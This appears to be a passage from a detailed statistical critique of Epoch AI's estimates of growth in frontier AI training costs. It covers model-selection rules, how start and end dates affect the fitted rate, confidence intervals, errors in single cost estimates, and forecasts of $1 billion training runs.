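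Later estimates partly test the two growth rates. The study projected that the most expensive run by the start of 2025 would cost about $60 million at the all-systems rate and about $10 million at the large-scale rate. Epoch AI's later table lists GPT-4, which OpenAI released six weeks after the study, at $40 million, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, at $50 million. The table includes servers, networks and electricity, which the 2023 study left out, but the two estimates for PaLM are close ($3 million and $3.2 million), so the comparison is reasonable.

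The all-systems rate did much better, even though it describes typical systems. That may be partly luck. The cost of the largest runs can't fall below the average, but there is no other obvious reason why it should follow the average over several years.

### Ten models, or three, or twenty?

In their 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues compared several ways of picking frontier models. Their main rule counted a model if it ranked among the top 10 by compute at its release. Using the top 3, top 5 or top 20 instead gave similar growth rates, and they call the result "moderately robust" to this choice. They settled on ten as a compromise, since a smaller number leaves few models for fitting a trend and a larger one includes models further from the frontier.

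They also tried rules that depend on the rest of the database, such as keeping a fixed percentage of the models. Under such a rule, adding small models to the database can change which models count as frontier. If Epoch AI added a hundred small models from 2023, the top 20% would include 20 more models, although the ten largest would be the same. The top-10 rule can go wrong only if the database lacks some of the largest models or has the wrong compute for them.

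Most of these rules gave similar growth rates. The exception was choosing models by their distance above the compute trend, which gave a flatter line. It works like this:

1. Fit a line to the logarithm of training compute against date, using all the models.
2. Measure how far each model lies above or below the line.
3. Keep the 20% of models that lie furthest above it.

This is the same as drawing a second line parallel to the first and keeping every model above it. The second line rises only as fast as compute in the whole database, which includes many models far from the frontier. Cottier and colleagues describe this line as artificially flat and say that it leaves out many earlier models.

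This flattens the cost trend. For example, the smallest model from late 2016 in Epoch AI's cost table is PolyNet, a vision model from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trained with 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The smallest from 2023 is the Chinese language model InternLM, with 10^24 FLOP. So the compute needed to qualify under the top-10 rule grew roughly 4.3-fold per year.

Now suppose a floor rose by only 3 times per year and stood at 10^24 FLOP when InternLM came out. In November 2016 it would have been about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, eleven times what PolyNet used. PolyNet would drop out, along with two Google models from the same months, Xception and MoE-Multi. These three cost between $600 and $10,000. GNMT, which cost $200,000, would stay. The average cost at the start of the period would be much higher and the models at the end would not change, so the line would be less steep.

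The 2023 study's large-scale group was selected by the same kind of rule. Sevilla and colleagues had defined the group by how far a model's compute exceeded the trend. The group's growth rate of 1.6 times per year therefore probably has the same bias, in addition to the effect of AlphaGo Zero.

The meaning of "large-scale" has also changed since then. In its model database, Epoch AI now applies the term to every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a fixed threshold that some AI regulations use. Because hardware gets cheaper, the least expensive run that qualifies costs less every year, so a cost trend fitted to this group would be a poor guide to frontier costs.

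### A $600 frontier model

Under the top-10 rule, a frontier model can be very cheap. GNMT came out in September 2016 and cost about $200,000, while PolyNet followed less than two months later and cost about $600. Both are in the table from Epoch AI, because so few developers were training large models in 2016 that PolyNet's compute was enough to qualify. By 2023 the field was more crowded and the range had narrowed:

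| | Late 2016 | 2023 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive model in the table | GNMT, $200,000 | GPT-4, $40 million | 2.3x |
| Least expensive model in the table | PolyNet, $600 | InternLM, $2 million | 3.4x |
| Ratio between the two | 330 | 20 | – |

The cost of the cheapest qualifying model grew faster than that of the most expensive one. A regression weights every model equally, so its growth rate reflects some of the faster growth at the bottom of the list as well as the growth at the top.

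Single models near the start of the period noticeably affect the estimated growth rate. Leaving out PolyNet, which cost $600, lowers the rate for the 51 models from 2.4 to 2.3 times per year. Leaving out only GNMT, which cost $200,000, raises it to 2.6.

The growth rate also depends on the kind of model. Of the 51 models, 15 have nothing to do with language. They play games, classify or generate images, or analyse proteins, and they include the expensive AlphaGo programs and OpenAI Five. Costs for the other 36 grew 3.1 times per year. Epoch AI's trends page gives a higher rate for training costs (3.5 times per year) than the 2024 study. This may be partly because the page measures compute growth on the top five language models since 2020, although the periods differ too.

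### Selecting by compute to measure cost

The top-10 rule ranks models by compute rather than cost, and the two rankings can differ a lot, as with AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. A developer with cheap hardware can make the list on a small budget, and one that spends heavily on inefficient training can miss it.

Ranking by compute still has a statistical advantage. The cost estimates could be several times too high or too low, and selecting models by cost tends to keep those whose costs are overestimated and drop those whose costs are underestimated. Selecting by compute keeps both kinds, so the errors can partly cancel. A cost rule would exclude Google's vision model ViT-G/14, for example, probably because its cost is underestimated. Epoch AI's table lists it at 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP and $4,000, or nine times as many operations per dollar as Gemini Ultra, which came out two and a half years later.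 The bias from selecting by cost would mostly raise the whole trend line, though, and would change its slope only if the errors were larger at one end of the period.

The same table gives a rough idea of how much the choice matters. One can keep every model that had at least 10% of the highest value up to its release, and measure that value first in compute and then in dollars:

| Rule, for models up to the end of 2023 | Models | Growth per year |
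|---|---|---|
| All models in the table | 51 | 2.4x |
| At least 10% of the record compute | 43 | 2.5x |
| At least 10% of the record cost | 28 | 2.0x |

AlphaGo Zero misses the compute limit by less than 2%, and including it would lower the growth rate in the second row to 2.3. The cost rule gives the slowest growth because it removes cheap early models like PolyNet, Xception and GPT-2 but keeps both AlphaGo programs. The test is incomplete because the table contains only models that ranked high in compute, so an expensive model that used little compute would be missing from all three rows.

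The growth rate of 2.0 better reflects how quickly the largest budgets have risen. For the cost of joining the ten most compute-intensive models, even 2.4 may be too low, because the cost of the cheapest way onto that list grew by about 3.4 times per year.

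## How do the start and end dates change the rate?

The four-model fit from GNMT to Grok 4 has a slope of 0.39 orders of magnitude per year, or growth of about 2.45 times per year. Dropping GNMT moves the start of the fit from September 2016 to May 2020 and raises the slope to 0.47, or growth of 2.9 times per year.

GNMT has this effect because it was expensive for its time. A line through the other three models, extended back to September 2016, gives a cost of about $38,000, and GNMT cost about five times as much. Including it therefore flattens the trend, as AlphaGo Zero flattened the large-scale trend in the 2023 study.

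How strongly a model pulls on the slope depends on how far its date is from the average date:

change in slope = change in log10 of cost × (model's date − average date) ÷ sum of squared date distances

The average date of the four models is June 2021. GNMT came out 4.7 years before that and GPT-3 only 1.1 years before, so the same percentage error in GNMT's cost changes the slope 4.5 times as much. Leaving out each model in turn gives a similar picture:

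| Model left out | Distance from average date | Slope (OOM per year) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 2.45 |
| GNMT | 4.7 years before | 0.47 | 2.94 |
| GPT-3 | 1.1 years before | 0.38 | 2.40 |
| GPT-4 | 1.7 years after | 0.39 | 2.47 |
| Grok 4 | 4.1 years after | 0.35 | 2.25 |

A later start also makes the fit more sensitive to each remaining model. Without GNMT, the models' dates are closer together, and the sum of their squared distances from the mean date falls from 42.9 to 13.1. If Grok 4 had cost twice the estimate, the growth factor would rise from 2.45 to 2.62 with GNMT in the fit, but from 2.94 to 3.36 without it.

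### The date tests in the 2023 study

Epoch AI checked its 2023 result by repeating the regression over several date ranges with both of its methods. Method 1 takes the price of compute from a trend line for all GPUs, while Method 2 takes it from the Nvidia chip actually used.

| Method | Period | Systems | Slope (OOM per year) | 90% CI | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2009 to 2022 | 124 | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.57 | 3.2 |
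| 1 | 2009 to August 2015 | 23 | 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 1 | September 2015 to 2022 | 101 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.61 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 20 October 2017 to 2022 | 83 | 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.80 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 2009 to 2022 | 48 | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.52 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2009 to August 2015 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.61 to 1.14 | 6.9 |
| 2 | September 2015 to 2022 | 39 | 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.55 | 2.2 |

The data are split at September 2015, when the first large-scale systems appeared. Moving the start from that date to 20 October 2017 raises the slope from 0.44 to 0.58. The later start leaves out every AlphaGo program, all of which had set cost records. Their removal can't explain all of the increase, because only four of the 18 systems removed are AlphaGo programs.

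The start and end dates of the full period are less meaningful. Epoch AI's GPU price data begin in 2006, so it used only systems published after that year, and the earliest of these with a compute estimate dates from 2009. The period ends in July 2022 because Epoch AI took its list of systems from the database in August 2022.

Method 1's slope changes fairly little with the start and end dates. Its four estimates lie between 0.44 and 0.58, and their intervals mostly overlap. Method 2's slopes range from 0.35 to 0.84, and the intervals for its early and late periods don't overlap. Epoch AI gives the slope of 0.84 little weight because it comes from only nine systems, and expects that more data would close most of the gap. That seems right. Both methods give the same slope when they use the same 48 systems, so the small sample explains Method 2's instability better than the chip prices do.

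Starting in September 2015 also makes the intervals much wider. For Method 1, the width grows from 0.12 to 0.34, although the sample shrinks only from 124 to 101. Epoch AI attributes this to costs varying more after 2015. The shorter period must also contribute, because the 23 early systems are furthest from the average date. If the systems were spread evenly within each period, removing those 23 would widen the interval by a factor of about 1.8; the actual factor was 2.8.

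All of these tests use the full set of notable systems. Epoch AI did not repeat them for the large-scale group.

### Ending in 2022 or in 2023

The cost table that accompanies Cottier and Rahman's data insight covers nearly nine years, so it allows a similar test for frontier models. Fitting a line to the models in each period gives these growth factors, with the number of models in brackets:

| First model from | Up to July 2022 | Up to December 2023 | Up to August 2024 | Up to July 2025 |
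|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 1.8 (43) | 2.4 (51) | 2.6 (58) | 2.7 (59) |
| January 2018 | 2.2 (36) | 3.3 (44) | 3.4 (51) | 3.5 (52) |
| January 2020 | 2.5 (22) | 4.6 (30) | 4.3 (37) | 4.6 (38) |

The same table of costs can give any rate from 1.8 to 4.6. The largest changes in each row come from moving the end date from July 2022 to December 2023. This adds only eight models, but all of them cost more than the line through the earlier 43 predicts. InternLM cost about three times the predicted amount and GPT-4 about 65 times.

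The end date therefore helps explain why Epoch AI's 2023 and 2024 studies disagree. Cutting off the 2024 study's table in July 2022, where the 2023 study stopped, lowers its rate from 2.4 to 1.8. That is close to the unrounded rate for the 2023 study's large-scale group, even though the two studies select models and estimate costs differently. Excluding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master raises the table's rate up to July 2022 from 1.8 to 2.1.

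The eight added models came out between November 2022 and December 2023, when the AI industry was expanding quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown by about 2.5 times per year since 2024. Those chips also run models for users, so the surge is only indirect evidence about training costs. But a cost trend that ends soon after the surge could easily be steeper than one that ends just before it.

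Moving the start date later also raises the rate, because the earliest models cost more than the later trend implies. The seven models from 2016 and 2017 had a typical cost (geometric mean) of about $31,000. The line through all the later models, extended back to the average date of those seven, gives about $1,900.

The early models may look expensive because a dollar bought much less compute then, based on the compute figures in the same table. Up to the end of 2019, compute grew by 4.1 times per year and cost by 1.8, so compute per dollar grew by 2.2 times per year. Since 2020, compute has grown by 5.1 times per year and cost by 4.6, so compute per dollar has grown by only 1.1 times per year. A few odd data points account for part of the difference. Without the two AlphaGo programs, the early growth in compute per dollar falls to 1.7. Without LUKE, FLAN and ViT-G/14, three models from 2020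 and 2021 with implausibly cheap compute, cost growth since 2020 falls to 4.0 and growth in compute per dollar rises to about 1.25.

The rest may be due to the one-time speedup from 16-bit calculations. If so, the savings from that speedup would lower the growth rate measured from 2016 but have little effect on the rate measured from 2020.

Growth estimates for short periods are less certain. The factor of 2.5 for January 2020 to July 2022 has a 90% confidence interval of 1.0 to 6.4, so it is compatible with no growth. Epoch AI had the same problem when estimating growth in compute. For notable models, it found growth of 4.1 times per year between 2010 and May 2024, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the period since February 2022 alone, the estimate was 4.4, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

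### Where does the 3.5 come from?

Epoch AI currently publishes two growth rates for training costs. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives 3.5 times per year, while Cottier and Rahman's data insight still gives 2.4. In June 2024, an earlier version of *Trends in AI*, titled *Machine Learning Trends*, gave 2 to 3 times per year "for the past eight years" and cited the 2024 cost study as its source.

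Epoch AI gives the rate of 3.5 times per year in a single sentence, without a start date, confidence interval or derivation. On the same page, it puts compute growth at 5 times per year since 2020. Dividing that by price-performance growth of 1.4 to 1.5 times per year gives 3.3 to 3.6. Epoch AI's analysis of training times uses a lower price-performance rate of 1.35, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.47, which gives 3.7. These calculations don't establish how Epoch AI got 3.5, but if it used this method, the figure is a rate for language models since 2020.

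A direct fit to costs gives a similar result. In the cost table, 28 language models since 2020 meet the top-five rule used for the compute figure, from Google's chatbot Meena to Grok 4. Their costs grew by 3.9 times per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.9. Without Grok 4, the rate is 3.6. So 3.5 times per year is a believable figure for large language models since 2020, and 2.4 is too low.

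The year 2020 was chosen because growth in the compute of the largest language models appears to have slowed around then. Epoch AI fitted a single line to the compute of the ten largest language models from June 2017 to May 2024 and found growth of about 10 times per year. A line with one bend fitted better. The bend was in mid-2020 (90% interval April 2019 to December 2021), around the release of GPT-3, and growth after it was 5.0 times per year. Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started out far smaller than the largest AI systems and grew unusually fast until they caught up.

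If price-performance improves by 1.4 times per year, those two compute trends imply cost growth of about 7 times per year since 2017 and 3.6 times per year since mid-2020. An earlier start date can bias the result in either direction. It makes growth look faster for language models, but slower in the cost table for all kinds of AI, because the early game-playing and translation systems were already expensive.

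The trend for all frontier models is just as sensitive. Epoch AI found that after the trend bends in early 2018, compute grew 4.2 times per year without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and 3.3 times with them. Allowing the trend to jump as well as bend raises the 4.2 to 4.8. Dividing each rate by 1.38, the yearly growth in price-performance from the 2024 study, gives cost growth of 3.0, 2.4 and 3.5 times per year. The match with the two published rates is probably a coincidence, since the 2024 study starts its trend before 2018, but it illustrates how small changes in the analysis can produce either rate.

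One can also test both rates by starting from an old model and predicting a newer one, as Epoch AI did for compute. Starting from GPT-3, it found that growth of 4 to 5 times per year predicted the compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to within about a factor of two. The same test for cost uses the estimates in Epoch AI's table:

| Starting model | Growth per year | Predicted cost of Grok 4 | Estimated cost of Grok 4 |
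|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020, $2 million | 2.4x | $180 million | $500 million |
| GPT-3, May 2020, $2 million | 3.5x | $1.2 billion | $500 million |
| OpenAI Five, December 2019, $4 million | 2.4x | $530 million | $500 million |
| OpenAI Five, December 2019, $4 million | 3.5x | $4.3 billion | $500 million |

If the test starts from GPT-3, Grok 4's estimated cost falls between the two predictions, and cost grows by a factor of 2.9 per year. If it starts from OpenAI Five, which came out less than six months earlier and cost twice as much, the lower rate predicts Grok 4's cost almost exactly. However, the test follows only the most expensive runs, while both published rates probably describe a wider group of models.

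### One cost estimate after August 2024

The only model in Epoch AI's table after Grok-2 (August 2024) is Grok 4 (July 2025). Any conclusion from the table about the most recent costs therefore depends on a single estimate.

Grok 4 has only a modest effect on the fit to all 59 models, because the other 58 limit how far one point can tilt the line. Removing it lowers the growth factor from 2.75 to 2.63. The factor would be 2.72 if Grok 4 had cost half the estimated $500 million, and 2.78 if it had cost twice that.

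Grok 4 makes a far bigger difference to the growth rate of the highest cost on record. GPT-4 cost $40 million in March 2023, and the most expensive model in the table by August 2024 was Llama 3.1 405B, at $50 million, so the record had grown by only 1.2 times per year. Eleven months later Grok 4 raised the record tenfold, which brought growth since GPT-4 to 3.0 times per year.

No comparable jump has appeared in the data since. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of the highest cost in Epoch AI's model database, shows a roughly tenfold increase since GPT-4, with the latest observation in July 2026. That is consistent with the most expensive model still being Grok 4, or one that cost not much more. If no developer had actually spent more by then, growth since GPT-4 would have slowed to about 2.1 times per year.

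Missing estimates are a more likely explanation than a halt in spending. The September 2026 version of Epoch AI's research summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It also reports that training compute grows by 5 times per year. At that rate, the largest run would have been about seven times as big as Grok 4 by that month. Either the growth slowed sharply or developers trained larger models without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their compute.

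The cost table also lacks many models released before Grok 4. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, but the table contains only eight models of about that size released by then. Some of the others may not have ranked among the ten largest when they came out, but the table also lacks GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Adding it at $400 million, the middle of Epoch AI's cost range on a logarithmic scale, would raise the growth factor from 2.75 to 2.85.

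The missing models from 2025 would probably raise the rate. The line through all 59 models is at about $31 million in July 2025, so another model from that month would steepen the line if it cost more than that and flatten it if it cost less. Epoch AI puts the cost of a run at 10^25 FLOP in the tens of millions of dollars, and many of the largest models of 2025 used several times that much compute. Nine more models at $50 million each, a tenth of the cost of Grok 4, would raise the growth factor to about 2.85, while nine at $20 million each would lower it to about 2.65.

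## How uncertain are the estimates?

The published confidence intervals show how far the fitted slope could differ from the true one by chance, assuming that costs follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale and that each model's deviation from that line is independent of the others'. They don't account for models missing from the data.

### What sets the width of an interval

The standard error of a slope depends on three things:

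standard error = *s* ÷ (σ × √*N*)

- *s* is the scatter, the typical vertical distance between a model and the line, in OOM. If *s* is 0.66, a typical model costs 4.6 times more or less than the line predicts.
- σ is the standard deviation of the release dates, in years.
- *N* is the number of models.

A 90% confidence interval extends about 1.7 standard errors to each side of the estimated slope. Halving its width requires four times as many models or half the scatter around the trend. Covering a longer period narrows the interval more than adding models within the same period. If analysts follow the frontier for twice as long and add the same number of models per year, the spread of dates and the number of models both double, and the interval becomes 2.8 times narrower. But a longer period only helps if the growth rate stays the same throughout.

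Cottier and colleagues don't list *s* or σ next to their results. They do give R-squared, which leads to the same standard error:

standard error = slope × √((1 ÷ R² − 1) ÷ (*N* − 2))

For the main fit, the standard error is 0.38 × √((1 ÷ 0.58 − 1) ÷ 39), or 0.052. Multiplying it by 1.685, the exact multiplier for 41 models, gives 0.087, so the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.47 OOM per year, as published. The formula also reproduces the published intervals for the fit without TPUs and the fit to rental prices.

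The table compares four published intervals. The spread of dates is calculated as if the models came out at an even pace within each period, and the typical distance from the line is derived from each published interval.

| Sample | Models | Spread of dates (σ) | Typical distance from the line | 90% CI (OOM per year) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 2023 study | 124 | 3.2 years | factor of 20 | 0.45 to 0.57 | 0.12 |
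| Frontier models, 2024 study | 41 | 2.0 years | factor of 4.6 | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Frontier models without TPUs | 22 | 2.0 years | factor of 3.5 | 0.37 to 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Large-scale systems, 2023 study, as published | 25 | – | – | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Large-scale systems, before rounding | 25 | 1.9 years | factor of 3.3 | 0.16 to 0.34 | 0.18 |

The estimate based on the 124 systems has the narrowest interval, even though those systems are the most widely scattered around their trend line. Their scatter, in orders of magnitude, is twice that of the 41 frontier models, but the systems are three times as numerous and cover a much longer period.

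Leaving out the TPU-trained models removes almost half the sample but widens the interval only from 0.18 to 0.20. The interval would have widened to 0.24 if the scatter had stayed the same, but the remaining 22 models lie closer to the line fitted to them, probably in part because their chips have market prices.

The interval for the 25 large-scale systems looks wide mainly because of rounding. A footnote in Epoch AI's 2023 study gives a more precise interval of 0.16 to 0.34. Ordinary rounding would turn this into 0.2 to 0.3, so Epoch AI seems to have rounded outwards. The 2024 study's slope of 0.38 lies inside the rounded interval but outside the more precise one.

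### How wrong can a single cost be?

Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times their amortized estimate for a GPU-trained model, and 0.2 to 5 times for a TPU-trained model. For Gemini Ultra, which was trained on TPUs, that means $6 million to $150 million. They calculated the cost many times, each time drawing every input at random from a set of plausible values.

Most of the uncertainty in a cost estimate comes from two inputs, chip-hours and chip prices. Chip-hours are accurate within a factor of three, and chip prices within a factor of two for GPUs or four for TPUs. If both GPU inputs were wrong by the full amount in the same direction, the cost would be off by a factor of six. That is unlikely, and combining the errors as the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms gives a factor of 3.7.

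GPT-3 shows how ordinary assumptions produce gaps of this size. Epoch AI's 2023 study put its cost at $1.1 million using the price of the actual chip, while another calculation gave $4.6 million. Epoch AI traced the difference to two assumptions:

| Assumption | Epoch AI | Other calculation | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top speed reached | 35% | 25% | 1.4x |
| Price per chip-hour | $0.52 | $1.50 | 2.9x |

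Together they raise the cost by a factor of four, which explains nearly the whole gap. The $0.52 is the hourly cost of a V100 if its purchase price is spread over two years of constant use. The $1.50 is what a cloud company charged to rent one for an hour.

Epoch AI also tried to list everything that could bias its 2023 costs. Bulk discounts and falling chip prices made the estimates too high, and correcting for both would multiply them by 0.46. Electricity, networking and cloud companies' profit margins made them too low, and correcting for those would double them. Epoch AI said it was surprised that the two corrections almost cancel. It still guessed that true costs were about twice its estimates, with a range of 0.4 to 10 times, because outside estimates were much higher. Outside estimates for PaLM ran from $9.2 million to $23.1 million, compared with Epoch AI's $3.2 million.

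Only BLOOM and OPT-175B allow a direct check of the estimates. They cost about 1.4 and 2.8 times their amortized estimates, which is within the published range for GPU-trained models. Both estimates were too low, but that would happen by chance one time in four if errors in either direction were equally likely.

The "known" costs are also uncertain. The whole BLOOM project used the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing, according to its web page. If the final run accounted for 37% of that, as Cottier and colleagues assume, it cost $0.7 million to $1.9 million, so the amortized estimate of about $0.85 million could even be slightly too high. The hourly cost in OPT-175B's training log was only approximate. Cottier and colleagues suggest that either the true rate was lower or the cluster cost more than its number of chips implies.

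Both models date from 2022, and adding one known cost from 2017 would provide only a weak check on the growth rate. If single estimates are as uncertain as the published range implies, comparing the 2017 model with these two would measure any drift only to within about 0.14 OOM per year at 90% confidence, which is wider than the 0.09 margin on the slope itself. With five known costs from each year, the margin would be about 0.07.

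### Why do independent errors mostly average out?

The published ranges for individual costs correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.34 OOM for GPU-trained models, 0.42 for TPU-trained ones, and 0.38 for the mix in the 2024 study. If the errors in all 41 costs are independent, substituting 0.38 for *s* in the first formula gives a typical error in the slope of 0.03 OOM per year, enough to change a growth factor of 2.4 to about 2.2 or 2.6. Overestimates of early and late costs tend to offset each other because they raise opposite ends of the line.

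The confidence interval already includes this error, because errors in the cost estimates add to the scatter around the line. They account for about a third of the squared scatter (0.38² / 0.66² ≈ 0.33). The rest comes from real differences between models, such as how cheaply each developer obtained its compute.

Even if Cottier and colleagues knew the exact cost of every model and found the same slope, their interval of 2.0 to 2.9 would narrow only to about 2.0 to 2.8.

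The 2023 study's bootstrap (random resampling) also showed that independent errors matter little. Multiplying each system's compute by its own random factor hardly changed the interval, and Epoch AI notes that even this small change may have been chance. The formula predicts a small effect, because the random factors have a standard deviation of 0.17 OOM, while the systems already scatter by about 1.3 OOM. Independent errors add as squares, so the total scatter rises by less than 1%.

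The standard formula assumes that the scatter is the same at every date, but Epoch AI's data became more scattered after 2015. The bootstrap allows for this by resampling the data. However, the test couldn't detect errors shared across systems, because it applied a separate random factor to each system.

A shared error that changes over time doesn't average out. If the method's overestimate had risen steadily from nothing to a factor of two over seven years, true growth of 2.2 times per year would appear as 2.4. Using 4,100 models instead of 41 would not reduce this error, but it would shrink the margin on the slope from 0.087 to 0.009. The interval would then exclude the true rate, which the wider interval from 41 models includes.

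In the first version of the 2024 paper, Cottier and colleagues give a different reason why growth is more certain than individual costs. They write that well-understood trends in compute drive the growth in cost. This is only partly reassuring, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in the compute of frontier language models, 4 to 6 times per year, is also 0.18 orders of magnitude wide.

### What do the intervals leave out?

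Each interval describes one set of models, one period and one way of calculating costs. Changing these can move the estimate outside the interval. The 2024 study's interval is 2.0 to 2.9, but changing only the start and end dates gives rates from 1.8 to 4.6 in Epoch AI's cost table. Leaving out the TPU-trained models raises the study's own rate to 3.0.

An interval also doesn't account for models missing from the data. Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that relying on public information may bias their dataset. As a possible example, they cite Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. The most expensive 2024 model in Epoch AI's table is Llama 3.1 405B, at $50 million. Amodei may have meant a broader cost than the table measures, or a run that finished later. If he was right about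 final runs, the table is missing one that cost about 20 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

The inputs also differ in quality. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its model database, explains that compute figures often have to be estimated and that the database records how confident each estimate is. An ordinary regression gives every model the same weight regardless of that confidence. The guide adds that for some older models the figure counts integer operations instead of floating-point operations. Any resulting error would fall mostly at the early end of the trend line, where it could change the slope.

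Finally, models from the same laboratory aren't independent, because they often share chips, suppliers, discounts and engineers. The estimates for Google's models also rely on the same guess about what a TPU costs, so if that guess is too low, all of them are too low. The standard formula, which assumes independence, reproduces the 2024 study's intervals to two decimal places, so the intervals don't account for these links.

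An error shared by all of a laboratory's cost estimates changes the estimated growth rate more if the laboratory entered late, because it then affects only the right-hand end of the trend line. If the laboratory's models are spread over the whole period, the error moves them all up or down and hardly changes the slope.

Suppose every laboratory contributed four models, half of the variance around the trend is shared by models from the same laboratory, and half of the variance in release dates lies between laboratories. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.32, and the interval widens from 2.0–2.9 to about 1.8–3.1. These proportions are invented, and measuring the real ones would require the full list of models with their developers.

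### A billion dollars by 2027?

Cottier and colleagues predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and applied their growth rate for 3.8 years:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 = $1.1 billion

This forecast was published without a range. The table repeats the calculation with other published growth rates. The last column starts from Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4, $490 million in July 2025.

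| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Cost at the start of 2027, from GPT-4 | Cost passes $1 billion, from GPT-4 | Cost at the start of 2027, from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Large-scale systems, 2023 study | $0.24 billion | January 2030 | $1.0 billion |
| 2.0x | Lower end of the 2024 interval | $0.56 billion | November 2027 | $1.4 billion |
| 2.4x | 2024 study | $1.1 billion | November 2026 | $1.8 billion |
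| 2.9x | Upper end of the 2024 interval | $2.3 billion | March 2026 | $2.4 billion |
| 3.5x | Epoch AI's current trends page | $4.7 billion | October 2025 | $3.1 billion |

Projecting forward from GPT-4, the 2024 study's interval for the growth rate gives a cost of $0.56 billion to $2.3 billion, and the full set of published rates gives costs that differ by up to a factor of 20. The $1 billion forecast is a reasonable central estimate, but costs could easily reach that level a year earlier or later than predicted.

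The starting cost is even less certain than the growth rate. At growth of 2.4 times per year, GPT-4's 90% range of $12 million to $160 million becomes $0.33 billion to $4.5 billion by 2027. Including the uncertainty in the growth rate widens this to roughly $0.3 billion to $5 billion. The growth rate would become the larger source of uncertainty only for forecasts more than about six and a half years ahead.

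The date when the cost reaches $1 billion also depends on the costing method, as Cottier and colleagues point out. If GPT-4's rental cost of $78.4 million grows at the rental rate of 2.5 times per year, it passes $1 billion around the end of 2025.

Grok 4 is a partial test of the forecast. Growth of 2.4 times per year from GPT-4 would put the cost at about $305 million in July 2025, and Grok 4's estimated cost was 1.6 times that. The difference is well within the error of a single estimate, especially since Epoch AI had to assume how much xAI scaled up training from its previous model, Grok 3. Starting the forecast from Grok 4 makes it less sensitive to the growth rate, because only a year and a half remains. Even the slowest rate in the table then gives about $1 billion.

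By July 2026 the same line reaches more than $700 million, well above the record of roughly $400 million in Poleg's chart. A lack of money is unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers far more than final training runs, but a $1 billion run would be only about a tenth of it. A developer could already have spent more than $1 billion on a training run without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate the cost.
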